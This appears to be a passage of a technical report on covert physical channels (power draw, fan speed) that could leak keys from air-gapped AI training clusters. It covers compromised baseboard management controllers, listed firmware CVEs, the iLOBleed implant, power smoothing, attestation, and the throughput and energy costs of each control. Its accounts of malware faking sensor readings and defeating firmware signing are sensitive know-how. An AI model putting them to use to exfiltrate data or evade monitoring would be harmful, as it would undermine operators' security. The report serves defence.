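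Malware can also weaken the smoothing without permission to change it. It can pause the workload long enough to fill the GB300's capacitors, which lets the rest of the swing through. It could also wear out the GB200's smoothing hardware early by keeping it burning extra power.

EasyRider's battery is much harder to exhaust, because smoothing uses so little of its capacity. When Jensen and colleagues turned off its charge-control software for a few hours, the battery drifted to about 62% full, which left room to smooth swings in both directions. An attacker who disabled the software would have to wait much longer for the smoothing to fail, and the operator could detect the drift with an independent charge alarm.

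### Evidence from real equipment

The suppression described here is inferred from power measurements. Choukse and colleagues, NVIDIA, and Jensen and colleagues tested whether their equipment met the grid's needs, and none of them tried to send a message through a smoothed rack.

Power smoothing that works very well for the grid may not be enough for security. NVIDIA reports that its new power shelf largely eliminated variations in the current a rack drew. If a 100-kilowatt rack's power still varied by 1%, a utility would hardly notice, but that 1-kilowatt variation would be 250 times PowerHammer's signal. The capacitors might reduce the variation much further at high frequencies, but the published test results do not include the variation remaining at each frequency.

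Alexakis and colleagues, who study attacks on the grid, ran the closest thing to a field test. With permission, they made several CPU nodes of one of the world's 20 fastest supercomputers switch between high and low load once a second. The supply voltage at their laboratory, which is about a kilometer away and connected to the same substation, began to rise and fall by 0.2 volts at the same rate.

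The supercomputer reportedly had batteries and flywheels, which the team thinks helped keep the effect small. The experiment did not include GPU smoothing, and the team did not repeat it with the storage disconnected, so it does not show how much the storage reduced the effect. The team also did not send any data, but the pattern was visible outside the facility. If a receiver could read one bit per one-second cycle, leaking a 256-bit key would take just over four minutes.

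An operator could test a smoothed rack by running a known load pattern on its CPUs and GPUs, first with the smoothing off and then with it on, while recording the current at the rack's input. The recording should cover frequencies from well below 1 hertz to at least 150 kilohertz, because a meter chosen for the grid's requirements would miss PowerHammer's band entirely.

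## When the management controller itself is compromised

Many of the protections described so far depend on the baseboard management controller. It sets the fan speeds, prevents root on the server from changing the operator's power limits, and reports whether both settings are holding. Malware inside the controller could disable these protections while still reporting normal readings.

### A second computer on the server board

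A BMC is a complete small computer. In *Lights Out*, a conference talk on flaws in these controllers, Moore (2026) describes a chip with its own processor, memory, flash storage, user accounts and usually its own copy of Linux. It starts as soon as the server has mains power, before any software runs on the main processors, and keeps running after the server shuts down until the mains power is cut.

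Administrators use the BMC to switch a server on and off, watch its screen, type on its keyboard, start it from another disk image and update its firmware. The BMC therefore connects to most of the board, including the fans, lights, power supplies and network cards. On NVIDIA's eight-GPU boards it also connects to a separate controller for the GPUs, the HGX Management Controller (HMC).

Some of these connections reach settings that the operating system appears to control. Moore found that six makers of AMD servers include a BMC command that can change the processor's power limit and its limit on performance states, which set the clock frequency. The firmware lists this command as open to ordinary user accounts, although Moore notes that a device may enforce stricter rules than it lists. Even if an operator fixes a CPU's clock frequency from the operating system, the BMC could still change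 it.

*PMFault* (2023) showed that the BMC on one Supermicro server board could reach the regulator that sets the CPU's voltage. The study was about causing errors and permanent damage, but raising the voltage also raises the power draw, even with the clock pinned and the workload steady. On a CPU that uses 200 watts for switching, a 5% increase in voltage would add about 20 watts, five times PowerHammer's signal. None of the studies discussed here sent data this way.

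Malware in the BMC survives reinstalling the operating system or replacing the server's disks because the BMC's firmware is on a separate flash chip. It can also survive a firmware update, because the BMC usually carries out the update itself, so the malware can block it and report success. To be sure of a clean controller, a technician has to rewrite the flash chip with external equipment or replace the board.

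### Lifting the locks and faking the readings

If an operator fixes a server's fans at 80% speed through the BMC, malware in the BMC could still switch them between 80% and 85% while reporting 80%. It could send a key about as fast as Fansmitter did, because it would control the fans directly instead of heating a chip and waiting for it to cool.

The malware could also vary a busy GPU's power draw by lowering and raising the limit set through the BMC. Power smoothing is similarly vulnerable if the operator sets it through Redfish.

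A compromised BMC may be able to find the key as well as send it. In 2019, researchers used the BMC in an HPE server to read the keys of NotPetya, a destructive disk-encrypting program, from the locked server's memory. Moore reports that such reads are harder on several Supermicro models, and that a server can block them with a hardware feature that restricts which memory other devices may access.

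No public report describes an implant that faked fan speeds or power readings. But the BMC collects and reports these figures, so malware with full control of it could replace them. One implant has already falsified its own firmware version, which is simpler than faking those readings.

### iLOBleed, the implant found in real servers

On December 28, 2021, the Iranian security company Amnpardaz reported malware in HPE's iLO 4, the baseboard management controller (BMC) in an older generation of HPE servers. Attackers had used it to wipe servers at Iranian organizations, according to The Record's *Threat actor uses HP iLO rootkit to wipe servers*. Security Affairs dates the malware's use to 2020 and quotes Amnpardaz as saying that firmware upgrades could not remove it.

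The implant, called iLOBleed, interrupted attempts to update the controller and then reported that they had worked. Eclypsium, a firmware security company, notes that the implant still left a sign that an alert administrator could spot.

According to HPE's advisory (reproduced in BugZero, 2022), the underlying flaw affected only iLO 4, and HPE had patched it in 2017. Attackers were therefore still using the implant about three years after a fix was available. iLOBleed destroyed data and is not known to have sent any through fans, lights or power.

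### Flaws in current servers

MegaRAC is BMC firmware that AMI supplies to many server makers. In March 2025, Eclypsium disclosed a flaw in it, CVE-2024-54085, that let an attacker bypass the controller's login over the network. The Hacker News (2025) lists HPE's eight-GPU Cray XD670 among the affected servers, along with Asus and ASRockRack products. AMI issued a patch on March 11, but each server maker then had to build it into its own firmware.

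*CVE-2024-54085*, an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, shows that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added the flaw to its catalog of known exploited vulnerabilities on June 25, 2025, 106 days after the patch, and set July 16 as the deadline for fixing it. It was the first BMC flaw in the catalog, according to Eclypsium's *A Historic First*. The listing is good evidence of real attacks, though it doesn't include who was attacked or what the intruders did with the controllers.

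INCIBE's *CVE-2024-0114* (2025) describes a flaw in NVIDIA's eight-GPU Hopper systems that could let a BMC administrator also become an administrator of the HMC, the GPU board's controller. NVIDIA fixed it, as heise online's *Various attacks on Nvidia's Hopper AI architecture conceivable* reported. In September 2025, GCVE (2025) published an entry for a flaw with the same effect in the newer GB200, GB300 and B300 systems. An operator therefore can't assume that the HMC is safe if the BMC is compromised.

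The record for 2026 is worse. In August, Moore, who co-founded the security company runZero, presented 123 confirmed flaws in management devices, 23 of them critical or high in severity. Most require a login to exploit, but four chains of flaws in three vendors' firmware require none. runZero names OpenBMC, Supermicro, HPE, Dell, AMI, Raritan, H3C and Fujitsu as affected.

Network World's *Out of band, out of mind* reported that most of these flaws had no patch at the time. OpenBMC matters most for AI clusters because it is shared open-source code, so one mistake can affect many products. Supermicro uses it in its newest servers, and NVIDIA uses it in its BlueField network cards. On September 15, runZero's *Lights Out* (todb, 2026) disclosed critical flaws in how OpenBMC handles logins and privileges.

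The table covers the main flaws with published identifiers.

| Published | Flaw | Products | Access the attacker needs | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | CVE-2024-54085 | Servers with AMI MegaRAC | Network access to the BMC, no password | Server maker's update containing AMI's patch |
| March 2025 | CVE-2024-0114 | NVIDIA Hopper, eight GPUs | BMC administrator | NVIDIA's HGX update |
| September 2025 | CVE-2025-7937 and CVE-2025-6198 | Several Supermicro boards | Ability to install BMC firmware | Firmware of January 2026, after earlier fixes failed |
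| September 2025 | CVE-2025-23337 | NVIDIA GB200, GB300 and B300 | BMC administrator | Newer firmware than GB200 1.2, GB300 0.8 or B300 0.6 |
| April 2026 | CVE-2026-20093 | Cisco UCS servers and related appliances | Network access to the BMC, no password | Cisco's update |
| May 2026 | CVE-2025-33242 | A microcontroller in NVIDIA's B300 | Remote user | NVIDIA's patch |
| 2026 | CVE-2026-7868 | IBM Power servers with OpenBMC | Read-only account | FW1110.30 or newer on Power 11 |

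The Cisco flaw let an attacker change any user's password, including an administrator's. Help Net Security's *Cisco IMC auth bypass vulnerability allows attackers to alter user passwords (CVE-2026-20093)* (2026) reported no known attacks at the time and no remedy except the update.

Cybersecurity Help's *SB20260507109* (2026) rates the B300 flaw low and describes the result as a denial of service, although the flaw's category, debug modes that override locks, sounds directly relevant to a locked setting.

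IBM's *Security Bulletin* describes a flaw that let read-only users make themselves administrators. An operator who gives monitoring software a read-only account relies on the BMC to enforce that restriction.

### What an air gap changes

An air gap blocks the most common route of attack, which is connecting to an exposed BMC over the internet. Help Net Security's *Exposed BMCs hand out password hashes before login* (2026) describes a July scan in which 36,872 controllers responded from the public internet, and about two-thirds of them disclosed data that helps an attacker guess a password. At one GPU provider that permits testing, the researchers recovered the factory passwords of two servers with current Supermicro boards.

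Covert channels matter only if malware is already inside the air-gapped cluster, and malware with root on a server can often command the server's baseboard management controller (BMC) over the internal connection without a password. runZero's *Join Us At Hacker Summer Camp* describes going from a compromised server to its BMC this way, and from there to the management network. Malware can then move between servers over the management network, even though the operator keeps that network separate for safety.

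Cluster software can provide another path to the BMC. Ironic, an OpenStack program that installs operating systems on physical servers, routinely sends commands to BMCs. OpenStack's *OSSA-2026-025* (2026) reports that anyone with permission to deploy a server could make Ironic send commands of their choosing to that server's BMC. Ironic releases 29.0.6, 32.0.2, 35.0.2 and 37.0.1 fix the flaw.

Operators may also look after internal equipment less carefully. In Moore's scans before the 2026 findings, 8.3% of management devices inside corporate networks could be taken over without a password, compared with 2% of those on the internet. With the new flaws, the figures rose to 29% and 23%. A guarded AI cluster may do better than these ordinary company networks, but keeping devices off the internet did not by itself make them safer.

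Patching takes longer behind an air gap because someone has to check each update and carry it in. Eclypsium warned that installing the MegaRAC patch requires downtime, and taking a server out of a synchronous training run interrupts the whole job. An operator who updates firmware only between training runs could easily leave servers unpatched for longer than the 106 days between AMI's patch and CISA's listing.

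An attacker could also exploit updates carried in by hand by swapping the file before it crosses the air gap. A flawed signature check would accept the tampered image. Binarly's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass* warns that someone could trick an administrator into installing such an image.

Tampering can also happen before delivery. Moore points out that network cards, power supplies and GPU boards share a management bus with the BMC, which reads their replies without checking who made them. A counterfeit or second-hand part could exploit a flaw in how the BMC reads those replies. An insider with physical access might not need a flaw. *PMFault* extracted the firmware from its test board with a hardware programmer and found it neither encrypted nor signed, so someone with the same access could have replaced it.

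### Signed firmware and a root of trust

A BMC that requires signed firmware installs only images that carry the maker's digital signature. A hardware root of trust also checks the firmware at every start, using code or a chip that the BMC cannot alter. NVIDIA's DGX H100 uses a separate chip, called an external root of trust. This defense works if the maker keeps its signing key secret, the signature covers everything the BMC runs, and the checking code has no mistakes.

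Each Supermicro BMC firmware image contained a table listing the parts that its signature covered. An attacker could change this table along with the firmware, and the image would still pass the signature check even though the BMC would run different code.

Supermicro patched the problem in January 2025. In September, Ivanov (2025) of the security company Binarly reported that his team had bypassed the patch and that a similar flaw in other products also defeated the root of trust. The Hacker News lists both flaws as medium severity, with scores of 6.6 and 6.4 out of 10. The next patches also failed, and Supermicro released a third set in January 2026.

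Ivanov (2026), in *Have you patched?*, tested the final versions on two boards (01.08.08 for the X12STW-F and 01.06.10 for the X13SEM-F) and concluded that they fix the problem and block a return to older firmware. He cautioned, however, that Supermicro had not replaced its signing keys, and that on the X13SEM-F the new checks run in the BMC's ordinary operating system, where an attacker with root access might bypass them.

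Firmware signing also usually doesn't cover configuration. Moore found that one maker's BMCs accept an unsigned configuration backup, which can install a program that runs at every start. The method changes no firmware, survives a reset, and worked on about four generations of hardware. Someone with the administrator's password can also change the fan speed without touching the firmware.

### Remote attestation

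Remote attestation lets another computer check which firmware a BMC started with. Before the firmware runs, the root of trust computes its hash, a short fingerprint. The checking computer sends a random number, and the root of trust uses a key that never leaves the chip to sign both the number and the hash. The random number prevents malware from replaying an old answer. If the hash doesn't match the maker's published value, the operator can take the server out of service.

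Attestation would have exposed an implant like iLOBleed, as long as the hash came from a chip that the implant didn't control. The root of trust must also measure the code that actually runs. If it relied on the same altered table as Supermicro's signature check, it could produce a correct hash for firmware that the BMC never ran.

It also misses anything outside the measurement, such as the planted configuration file or malware that enters the BMC's memory after startup. Such malware is a serious risk because BMC software often lacks ordinary protections. NVIDIA's security team found a flaw in one BMC's firmware that an attacker could use before logging in, and the firmware had none of the standard defenses that make such flaws harder to exploit. Regularly cutting mains power to every BMC and then restarting it would clear malware that exists only in memory.

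### Isolating the controller from the network and the server

An isolated management network works if none of the devices on it are compromised. One infected BMC can attack the other controllers, so Moore recommends a separate virtual network for each device, where the equipment allows it.

Moore also recommends a dedicated port for the BMC. Many boards let the BMC share the server's port instead, and a management command can switch it between the two. A BMC that the operator has connected only through the dedicated port may therefore still be able to move itself onto the production network. Filters on the network switch can prevent this, because neither the server nor its BMC controls them.

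An air gap leaves the connection between a server and its BMC open, but the operator can close it. On the DGX H100, NVIDIA's BMC version 24.01.05 added the option to limit the management commands available to the operating system or hide the interface entirely. The drawback is that tools on the server can no longer read the BMC's sensors directly.

A server may have more than one such connection. HPE's iLO has its own internal channel, and two generations of a widely used BMC chip, the ASPEED AST2400 and AST2500, have hardware links that give the server direct access to the BMC's memory. Firmware can switch these links off. Researchers disclosed the problem in January 2019, but affected products shipped for years afterward. Closing every connection also doesn't help if the BMC was compromised before delivery.

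### Limits fixed in hardware

A limit counts as fixed only if no command can change it. Many modern power supplies and voltage regulators store their limits as settings, and Moore found that the BMCs of 17 of 19 vendors offer a general command for sending data to chips on the board, including those in power supplies. An operator should treat such a limit as a firmware setting that malware in the BMC could rewrite.

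A simpler option for fans is to disconnect the control wire. A standard four-wire fan then runs at full speed, and the BMC can't use that wire to change it. This assumes that the BMC can't vary the fan's supply voltage or cut its power, which depends on the board. Running the fans constantly at full speed also uses more energy.

Power is harder to fix in hardware, because a fuse or an overcurrent limit sets only a ceiling.

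### Sensors that bypass the BMC

An independent sensor can reveal that a BMC is faking its readings, but only if the sensor has its own connection to a separate logging computer and measures the right quantity quickly enough.

A power meter on the rack is a poor way to catch a fan signal. In the earlier estimate, eight fans at 60% speed drew 216 watts. Speeding them up by 6%, the change used in the fastest fan experiment, adds about 41 watts, or less than 1% of the draw of a server using over 6 kilowatts. Normal changes in the workload would hide that increase. A separate circuit that reads the fan's speed wire would show the 6% change. It should take a reading at least every two seconds, because each bit in that experiment lasted four seconds.

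Rack meters are more useful for catching false power readings. If malware switches one GPU's power limit between 500 and 200 watts while the BMC reports a steady 500, the meter would read 300 watts below the total expected from the BMC's figures half the time. Operators can also compare the BMC's figures with those from the GPU driver. Malware on the server could fake the driver's figures too, but it would have to keep both sets of false figures consistent.

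The meter may have the same weaknesses as the BMC. Many rack meters are part of networked power distribution units, and runZero's list of affected products includes power equipment from Raritan. A simple sensor with no remote configuration is safer, as long as its detailed logs stay inside the secure area.

### Which controls still work

The table ranks the controls by how much they depend on the BMC, starting with the most independent.

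| Control | Dependence on the BMC | What malware in the BMC could do |
|---|---|---|
| Passive filters made of inductors and capacitors | None | Nothing by command |
| Tape over lights | None | Nothing by command |
| Fans with the control wire disconnected | None, if their supply voltage is fixed | Stop them by switching the server off |
| EasyRider's analog battery circuit | None, if its charging software runs elsewhere | Nothing by command |
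| GB300 power-shelf capacitors | Depends on whether the BMC can configure the shelf | Possibly change the shelf's settings or firmware |
| GPU clocks pinned from the server, and filler software | Indirect | Lower the GPU's power limit, which slows the clock |
| Idle states disabled in the BIOS | Indirect | Change the BIOS settings before the next restart |
| GPU power floors and ramp limits | High if set through Redfish | Change the floor or switch smoothing off |
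| Fixed fan speeds, fan curves and power caps set in the BMC | Complete | Change them and report the old values |

The controls at the top also weaken signals that the BMC creates. If malware in the BMC raises and lowers a GPU's power limit once a second, EasyRider's battery circuit would remove nearly all the swing from the rack's supply current, because it responds to changes in current regardless of their cause. Slower changes would get through more easily, but they would delay a synchronous training run for longer, and the operator could notice the delay without consulting the BMC.

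## Throughput and energy costs in synchronous training

A control that slows one GPU in a synchronous run slows the whole run, so small delays are expensive. At a 100-megawatt site, losing 1% of throughput would waste roughly $5.7 million of hardware a year, assuming the GPUs last five years. This estimate assumes the site has about 55,000 GPUs, scaled down from the 150-megawatt site with 83,000 GB200 GPUs that Ardestani and colleagues describe. It also uses Jensen and colleagues' price of $3.7 million for a GB200 rack, or about $51,000 for each of its 72 GPUs.

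Using 1% more electricity costs the same site about $0.9 million a year at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour. One percent of throughput is therefore worth about six times as much as one percent of electricity, even without counting the cost of the building and the network.

### Why one slow GPU delays all the others

During a training step, GPUs repeatedly stop calculating to combine their results in what engineers call a collective operation. Each GPU enters the collective when its own calculations end, and none can finish until the last one has arrived:

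wait = arrival time of the last GPU − the GPU's own arrival time

Suppose a step takes 10 seconds and one of 10,000 GPUs runs 1% slower than the rest. That GPU finishes 100 milliseconds late, and the other 9,999 sit idle until it does. Each step wastes about 1,000 GPU-seconds. A faster network would not shorten the wait, because the late GPU has nothing to send yet.

Devraj, Bowen and Singh (2026), in *The Cost of Synchronization in GPU Scale-Up Domains*, measured how long GPUs waited for one another in about 300,000 collectives while fine-tuning four language models. GPUs of the same model, doing the same work, reached the same collective hundreds to thousands of microseconds apart. In groups of eight that split each layer's calculations, waiting took up nearly 40% of communication time. They traced 78% of the waiting to differences in how long matrix multiplications took, and suspect that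 the GPUs' automatic clock boosting causes much of it.

A slow GPU also lowers the power draw of the others in the job. When Ardestani's team lowered the power limit on one host during training, the GPUs on the other hosts drew less power too, because they had to wait. Malware on a single server could therefore produce a much larger power signal than that server could alone. The delays would show up in the step times, so operators should check those for patterns as well as slowdowns.

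### How much GPUs already vary

Several studies have measured how much GPU performance varies without any security control. *AI Benchmark Democratization and Carpentry* (2025) describes a study of five GPU clusters in which performance varied by 8% on average and 22% at most. The slowest GPUs took up to 1.5 times as long as the median GPU. The most compute-intensive programs varied most because the GPUs' power management kept adjusting clock speeds.

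*PRISM* (2025), a study of how to predict training times, ran small test programs on production clusters with four generations of NVIDIA GPUs. The time for the same matrix multiplication varied by 1.6 to 14% between GPUs and by 1 to 6.5% between repeated tests on a single GPU. A100 clocks differed by up to 500 megahertz, which corresponded to a 140-watt difference in power.

*Lit Silicon* (2025), which examines uneven temperatures inside GPU servers, found one server in which a single GPU held up the others in almost every iteration. In a second, identical server, several different GPUs caused the delay, although one of them was responsible most of the time.

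*Guard* (2026), a study of how to find slow machines in large training runs, attributes many slow GPUs to heat and faulty power delivery. In one example, the step time fell from 8.7 to 8.4 seconds, which would shorten a 30-day run by about a day.

Other evidence suggests that GPU speed matters less. *Straggler Tolerant and Resilient DL Training on Homogeneous GPUs* (2025) examined 350 training jobs and found no stragglers caused by GPU computation. Slow communication affected 83% of the jobs and slow data preparation 18%, and stragglers of all kinds added about 32% to training time. These results may be compatible with the others. A difference of 1 or 2% in computing time would be hard to detect among iteration times that often changed by more than 20%, though such small differences matter more when thousands of GPUs have to wait for the slowest.

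### The cost of independent random clocks

Suppose the firmware gives every GPU a new random clock speed at the start of each step, so that computing times vary with a standard deviation of 1%. Assume also that the whole step consists of calculations whose speed depends on the clock. The step ends when the slowest of the N GPUs finishes:

step time = max(t₁, t₂, …, t_N)

If the times follow a normal distribution, the chance that all N GPUs finish at most x standard deviations later than average is Φ(x)^N, where Φ(x) is the chance that one GPU does. About one GPU in 10,000 takes more than 3.7 standard deviations longer than average, so a run with 10,000 GPUs will typically include one such GPU in each step. Averaged over many steps, the slowest GPU finishes 3.85 standard deviations later than average, so the expected delay is about 3.9%. The delay is 1.4% with eight GPUs and only 4.4% with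 100,000.

Changing the clock more often reduces the delay because each GPU's fast and slow periods partly cancel out. With k independent changes in a step, the standard deviation of the step time falls by a factor of √k.

| Clock changes per step | Standard deviation for one GPU | Expected delay, 10,000 GPUs | Expected delay, 100,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 3.9% | 4.4% |
| 10 | 0.32% | 1.2% | 1.4% |
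| 100 | 0.10% | 0.39% | 0.44% |
| 1,000 | 0.03% | 0.12% | 0.14% |

The table assumes that the GPUs wait for each other only once per step, but many training jobs exchange results within every layer. Suppose groups of eight GPUs exchange results 100 times per step and the clocks change once in each interval between exchanges. Each group then loses an average of 1.4% per interval, and these losses do not cancel. Including the differences between groups, the total delay for 10,000 GPUs is about 1.6%, four times the figure in the table.

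The added delay is smaller if the GPUs already vary. Independent variations combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so adding 1% to an existing 2% gives 2.2%. The expected delay for 10,000 GPUs then rises from 7.7% to 8.6%, an increase of 0.9 percentage points, compared with 3.9 if the GPUs did not already vary.

Real variation may also produce more very slow results than a normal distribution predicts. Devraj and colleagues fitted a model to their measurements in which waiting grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of GPUs, which is faster than under a normal distribution.

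An operator can rule out extreme random clock speeds by drawing them uniformly from a fixed range. A range of 1.7% either side of the average has the same 1% standard deviation, and no GPU runs more than about 1.7% below the average. But the average must itself be 1.7% below the fastest clock that the GPUs can sustain. In a large job, some GPU will almost always be near the bottom of the range, so the whole job runs about 3.5% below full speed.

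This is a large slowdown for very little noise. A 1% change in clock frequency, with the matching change in voltage, alters a GPU's switching power by about 2%. That is 20 watts for a GPU that uses 1,000 watts for switching, whereas malware that moves a GB200 between idle and full load changes its power by 960 watts. Varying the clock frequency with a standard deviation of 10% would add about 200 watts of noise, but with one change per step it would slow a 10,000-GPU job by nearly 40%.

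### Using the same random clock on every GPU

If all the GPUs follow the same random sequence, they speed up and slow down together, so none has to wait for another. Throughput falls only because the average clock is lower.

When all GPUs follow the same sequence of clock speeds, the whole site's power rises and falls with the clock. If the power of each of 100,000 GPUs varies independently with a standard deviation of 20 watts, most of the changes cancel and the total has a standard deviation of about 6 kilowatts. With a shared sequence, the standard deviation of the total is 2 megawatts, so a range of two standard deviations either side of the average covers 8 megawatts. In the example from Choukse and colleagues, the utility allowed a 100-megawatt job to vary by only 10 megawatts. Changing the clock speed every second or every few seconds would also put these swings in the frequency range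 where utilities want to limit them.

A shared sequence is also less secure. An attacker could measure the noise on a clean rack and subtract it from the signal of an infected one. Malware that can read its GPU's clock would have the sequence for the entire site.

As a compromise, the GPUs in each 72-GPU rack could share a sequence, so they would not delay each other. A group of 10,000 GPUs would then behave like about 139 independent units. With one clock change per step, the expected delay would fall from 3.9% to 2.6%. Each rack's power would still vary by about 1.4 kilowatts, but changes in different racks would mostly cancel at the site's grid connection.

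### Pinning clocks at a speed every GPU can sustain

Pinning GPU clocks avoids random delays, but the operator has to choose a clock speed that the slowest GPU can sustain. This reduces throughput only slightly if one GPU is permanently slow, as in the first *Lit Silicon* server, because the others were already waiting for it. Throughput falls more when a different GPU is slow each time, because automatic clocks would let the others run faster until the next exchange.

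Pinning clocks can speed up training if it removes enough waiting. Suppose computing times vary by 2% and pinning reduces this to 0.5%. For 10,000 GPUs, the expected delay falls from 7.7% to 1.9%. The job finishes sooner if the pinned clock is no more than about 5% below the average automatic clock.

Devraj's team found that pinning reduced but did not eliminate the waiting, and slowed training by up to 14%. That is more than shorter waits could plausibly recover. If communication takes 12% of a step and 40% of that is waiting, removing all of the waiting would save only about 5% of the step.

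An operator who pins clocks for security may need to set them even lower, because the chips must sustain that speed in worst-case conditions that ordinary training may never reach.

Removing the slowest GPUs would let the operator raise the pinned clock for the rest. To find them, the operator should compare how long each GPU takes to do the same calculation, because checking the clock alone will miss some. According to *Guard*, servers that drew 10 to 15% less power than the cluster average also computed more slowly, although their clocks and utilization looked normal.

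### Power caps and the cost of locking them

A power cap reduces a GPU's speed by a smaller percentage than its power draw. Ardestani and colleagues simulated large training jobs at several power limits to decide how many GB200s to buy for a fixed supply of electricity.

| Limit per GPU | Performance per GPU | Total throughput from the same site power |
|---|---|---|
| 1,200 watts | 100% | 100% |
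| 1,000 watts | 95% | 109% |
| 900 watts | 88% | 106% |

At 1,000 watts, each GPU is 5% slower, but the site can power more of them. The GB200's memory bandwidth stays the same down to 1,000 watts but drops by 15% at 800. Meta planned for 960 watts, but after measuring the finished cluster, it raised the limit to 1,020, which improved performance by 2 to 3%.

A lower cap also shrinks the signal malware can produce. If a GPU idles at 240 watts, a 1,000-watt cap reduces its maximum power swing from 960 watts to 760, a loss of about 2 decibels. The benefit is small, but an operator who has already capped the GPUs to fit more of them into the site gets it without giving up anything more.

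The operator should cap all the GPUs in a job equally. Suppose a 10,000-GPU job must cut its power draw by 20 kilowatts. Taking 2 watts from each GPU would hardly slow the job. Taking 200 watts from each of 100 GPUs would slow those GPUs by about 5%, and the other 9,900 would wait for them.

Meta also changes the caps while jobs are running. When part of the power supply reaches 97% of its limit, a program called Dimmer gradually lowers the caps on the GPUs fed by that part. This lets Meta run the GPUs closer to the site's power limits, and Ardestani's team credits it with about 2% more throughput. An operator who locks the caps to keep malware from changing them would give up that gain, worth about $11 million a year at the 100-megawatt site.

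### Power floors and filler software

The main cost of a GPU power floor is electricity. Choukse and colleagues simulated a 90% floor and found a 10.5% energy overhead. At a site that averages 100 megawatts and trains all year, that overhead would add 10.5 megawatts, or about 92 gigawatt-hours and $9.2 million a year. Removing the extra heat takes more energy. Mughees and colleagues assume that data centers use 10 to 20% more energy than their computing equipment does. If that additional use grew in proportion to the computing load, the power floor would add a total of 101 to 110 gigawatt-hours a year.

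The overhead depends on how long the GPUs pause. If a GPU draws its full TDP while working and 20% of it while paused, a floor adds this share to its energy use:

added energy = d × (F − 0.2) / (1 − 0.8d)

Here d is the share of time the GPU spends paused and F is the floor as a fraction of TDP. The simulated 10.5% corresponds to a GPU that pauses about 13% of the time.

| Share of time paused | Added energy, 65% floor | Added energy, 90% floor |
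|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.3% | 3.6% |
| 13% | 6.5% | 10.2% |
| 20% | 10.7% | 16.7% |
| 30% | 17.8% | 27.6% |

Better training software that shortens the pauses would therefore also make a floor cheaper.

The ramp limits that come with a power floor slow training slightly. If failures restart a job eight times a day and each climb to the floor takes 21 seconds, the climbs take about 0.2% of the day. Choukse's team rates the performance of GPU smoothing as medium, the same rating it gives filler software.

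A power floor may be a much greater burden at a site that is short of power. Circuit breakers respond to sustained overloads rather than momentary peaks, so an operator like Meta can plan for average power and fit in more GPUs. If a floor raises the average by 10.5%, a site at its limit would have to run up to 9.5% fewer GPUs. Floors can also conflict with power caps. A 90% floor on a GB200 is 1,080 watts, which is above Meta's 1,020-watt cap, so Meta would have to lower the floor or raise the cap.

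Filler software has the same energy problem, and it also takes computing time from the training job. Firefly also occupies part of the connection between the processor and the GPU. Its throughput loss of up to 5% would cost the 100-megawatt site as much as $28 million a year, while Meta's simpler filler, with a loss of under 3%, would cost less than $17 million. The GPU's own power floor seems the better choice where its 90% limit is high enough.

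The wear on the GB200's smoothing hardware is harder to estimate, and it grows with the energy the hardware burns. Holding an idle GPU at a 90% power floor draws an extra 840 watts. During training that pauses 13% of the time, the same floor draws an extra 109 watts on average. One idle hour would therefore use about as much extra energy as eight hours of training, so an operator who keeps the floor on between jobs could wear out the hardware much sooner than expected.

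### What rack storage costs

Rack storage avoids most of this waste, but the operator has to buy the equipment. The parts for EasyRider's 10-kilowatt prototype cost about $3,500, or 35 cents a watt. Jensen's team calculates that storage at this price would add less than 1.25% to the cost of a GB200 rack. Storage for 100 megawatts would cost $35 million at the same price.

If the storage replaced a 90% floor that wastes $9.2 million of electricity a year, it would pay for itself in just under four years, well within the predicted battery life of 10 to 60 years. This estimate counts only the price of parts, so assembly, installation and rack space would add to it. Mass production could lower the price, and so could a smaller battery, since the prototype's is larger than it needs to be.

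Storage also loses energy, because all of the rack's power passes through EasyRider's voltage converter and the battery loses some each time it charges and discharges. Each 1% lost would amount to 8.8 gigawatt-hours a year at the 100-megawatt site, so the losses would have to approach 10% before a floor used less energy.

Jensen and colleagues found that the EasyRider prototype used 19% less energy than filler software on a server with two old Titan X GPUs. *Active Filter Design* instead reports that the software used 19% more, which would make the saving 16%. Part of the saving came from avoiding the filler's 41-second warm-up. This would matter far less in a training run lasting weeks, so a large cluster would probably save a smaller percentage.

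Energy storage in the rack does not slow the GPUs. An operator who also uses the GPU's ramp limits at the start and end of jobs, as Choukse and colleagues recommend, loses only about 0.2%, as estimated above.

### Separating the cost of secrecy from the cost of the grid

An operator who needs to smooth power draw for the grid has already paid for much of the protection that smoothing gives against covert channels. Jensen's team reports that some proposed data centers have failed to get permission to connect because of the power swings that training can cause. Such a site must pay for storage or a power floor to get electricity at all. GB300 racks also come with capacitors, whether or not the operator wants them for secrecy.

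The cost of secrecy is only the added cost of running stricter controls than the operator would run anyway. Suppose a utility would accept a 65% power floor, but the operator chooses 90% to prevent leaks. If GPUs pause 13% of the time, the higher floor adds 3.6 percentage points to energy use, or about 32 gigawatt-hours and $3.2 million a year at the 100-megawatt site.

Keeping the power floor on while GPUs are idle is also a cost of secrecy, because the grid only requires power draw to fall gradually when a job ends. If the site's 55,000 GPUs are idle for 5% of the year, holding them at a 90% floor during that time uses about 20 gigawatt-hours and costs $2 million.

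Energy storage for key servers without GPUs would also serve only secrecy, but there are few such servers. At EasyRider's price, storage for 1 megawatt of them would cost a one-time $350,000, while a 14% slowdown from pinned clocks would cost the site about $79 million a year. An operator should therefore protect the key servers first and pin the training GPUs' clocks only if a specific threat justifies it.

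The table compares the controls. The throughput figures apply to a synchronous job unless the last column gives a different setting.

| Control | Throughput cost | Energy cost | Source of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent random clocks, 1% standard deviation, one change per step | 3.9% with 10,000 GPUs, 4.4% with 100,000 | Small | Estimated |
| The same random clock on every GPU | Only the reduction in average clock | Small, but the site's power swings by megawatts | Estimated |
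| Pinned GPU clocks | Up to 14% | Lower power for a longer time | Throughput measured |
| GPU power cap of 1,000 watts instead of 1,200 | 5% per GPU | About 12% less GPU energy for the same work | Throughput simulated, energy estimated |
| Locked power caps | About 2% | Small | Estimated from the gain Meta reports for adjustable caps |
| 90% GPU power floor | About 0.2% from slower restarts | 10.5% | Throughput estimated, energy simulated |
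| Firefly filler software | Under 5% | Similar to a power floor | Throughput measured, energy estimated |
| Meta's filler software | Under 3% | Probably similar to a power floor | Throughput measured, energy estimated |
| EasyRider rack storage | None expected | Converter and battery losses, but 16 to 19% less energy than filler software | Energy measured on a two-GPU server |
| Maya's moving power target | Run times 47% longer | About the same per job | Measured on ordinary processors, not in a synchronous job |
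| Fans fixed at full speed, 8,000 GPUs | None | 6.9 gigawatt-hours a year | Estimated |
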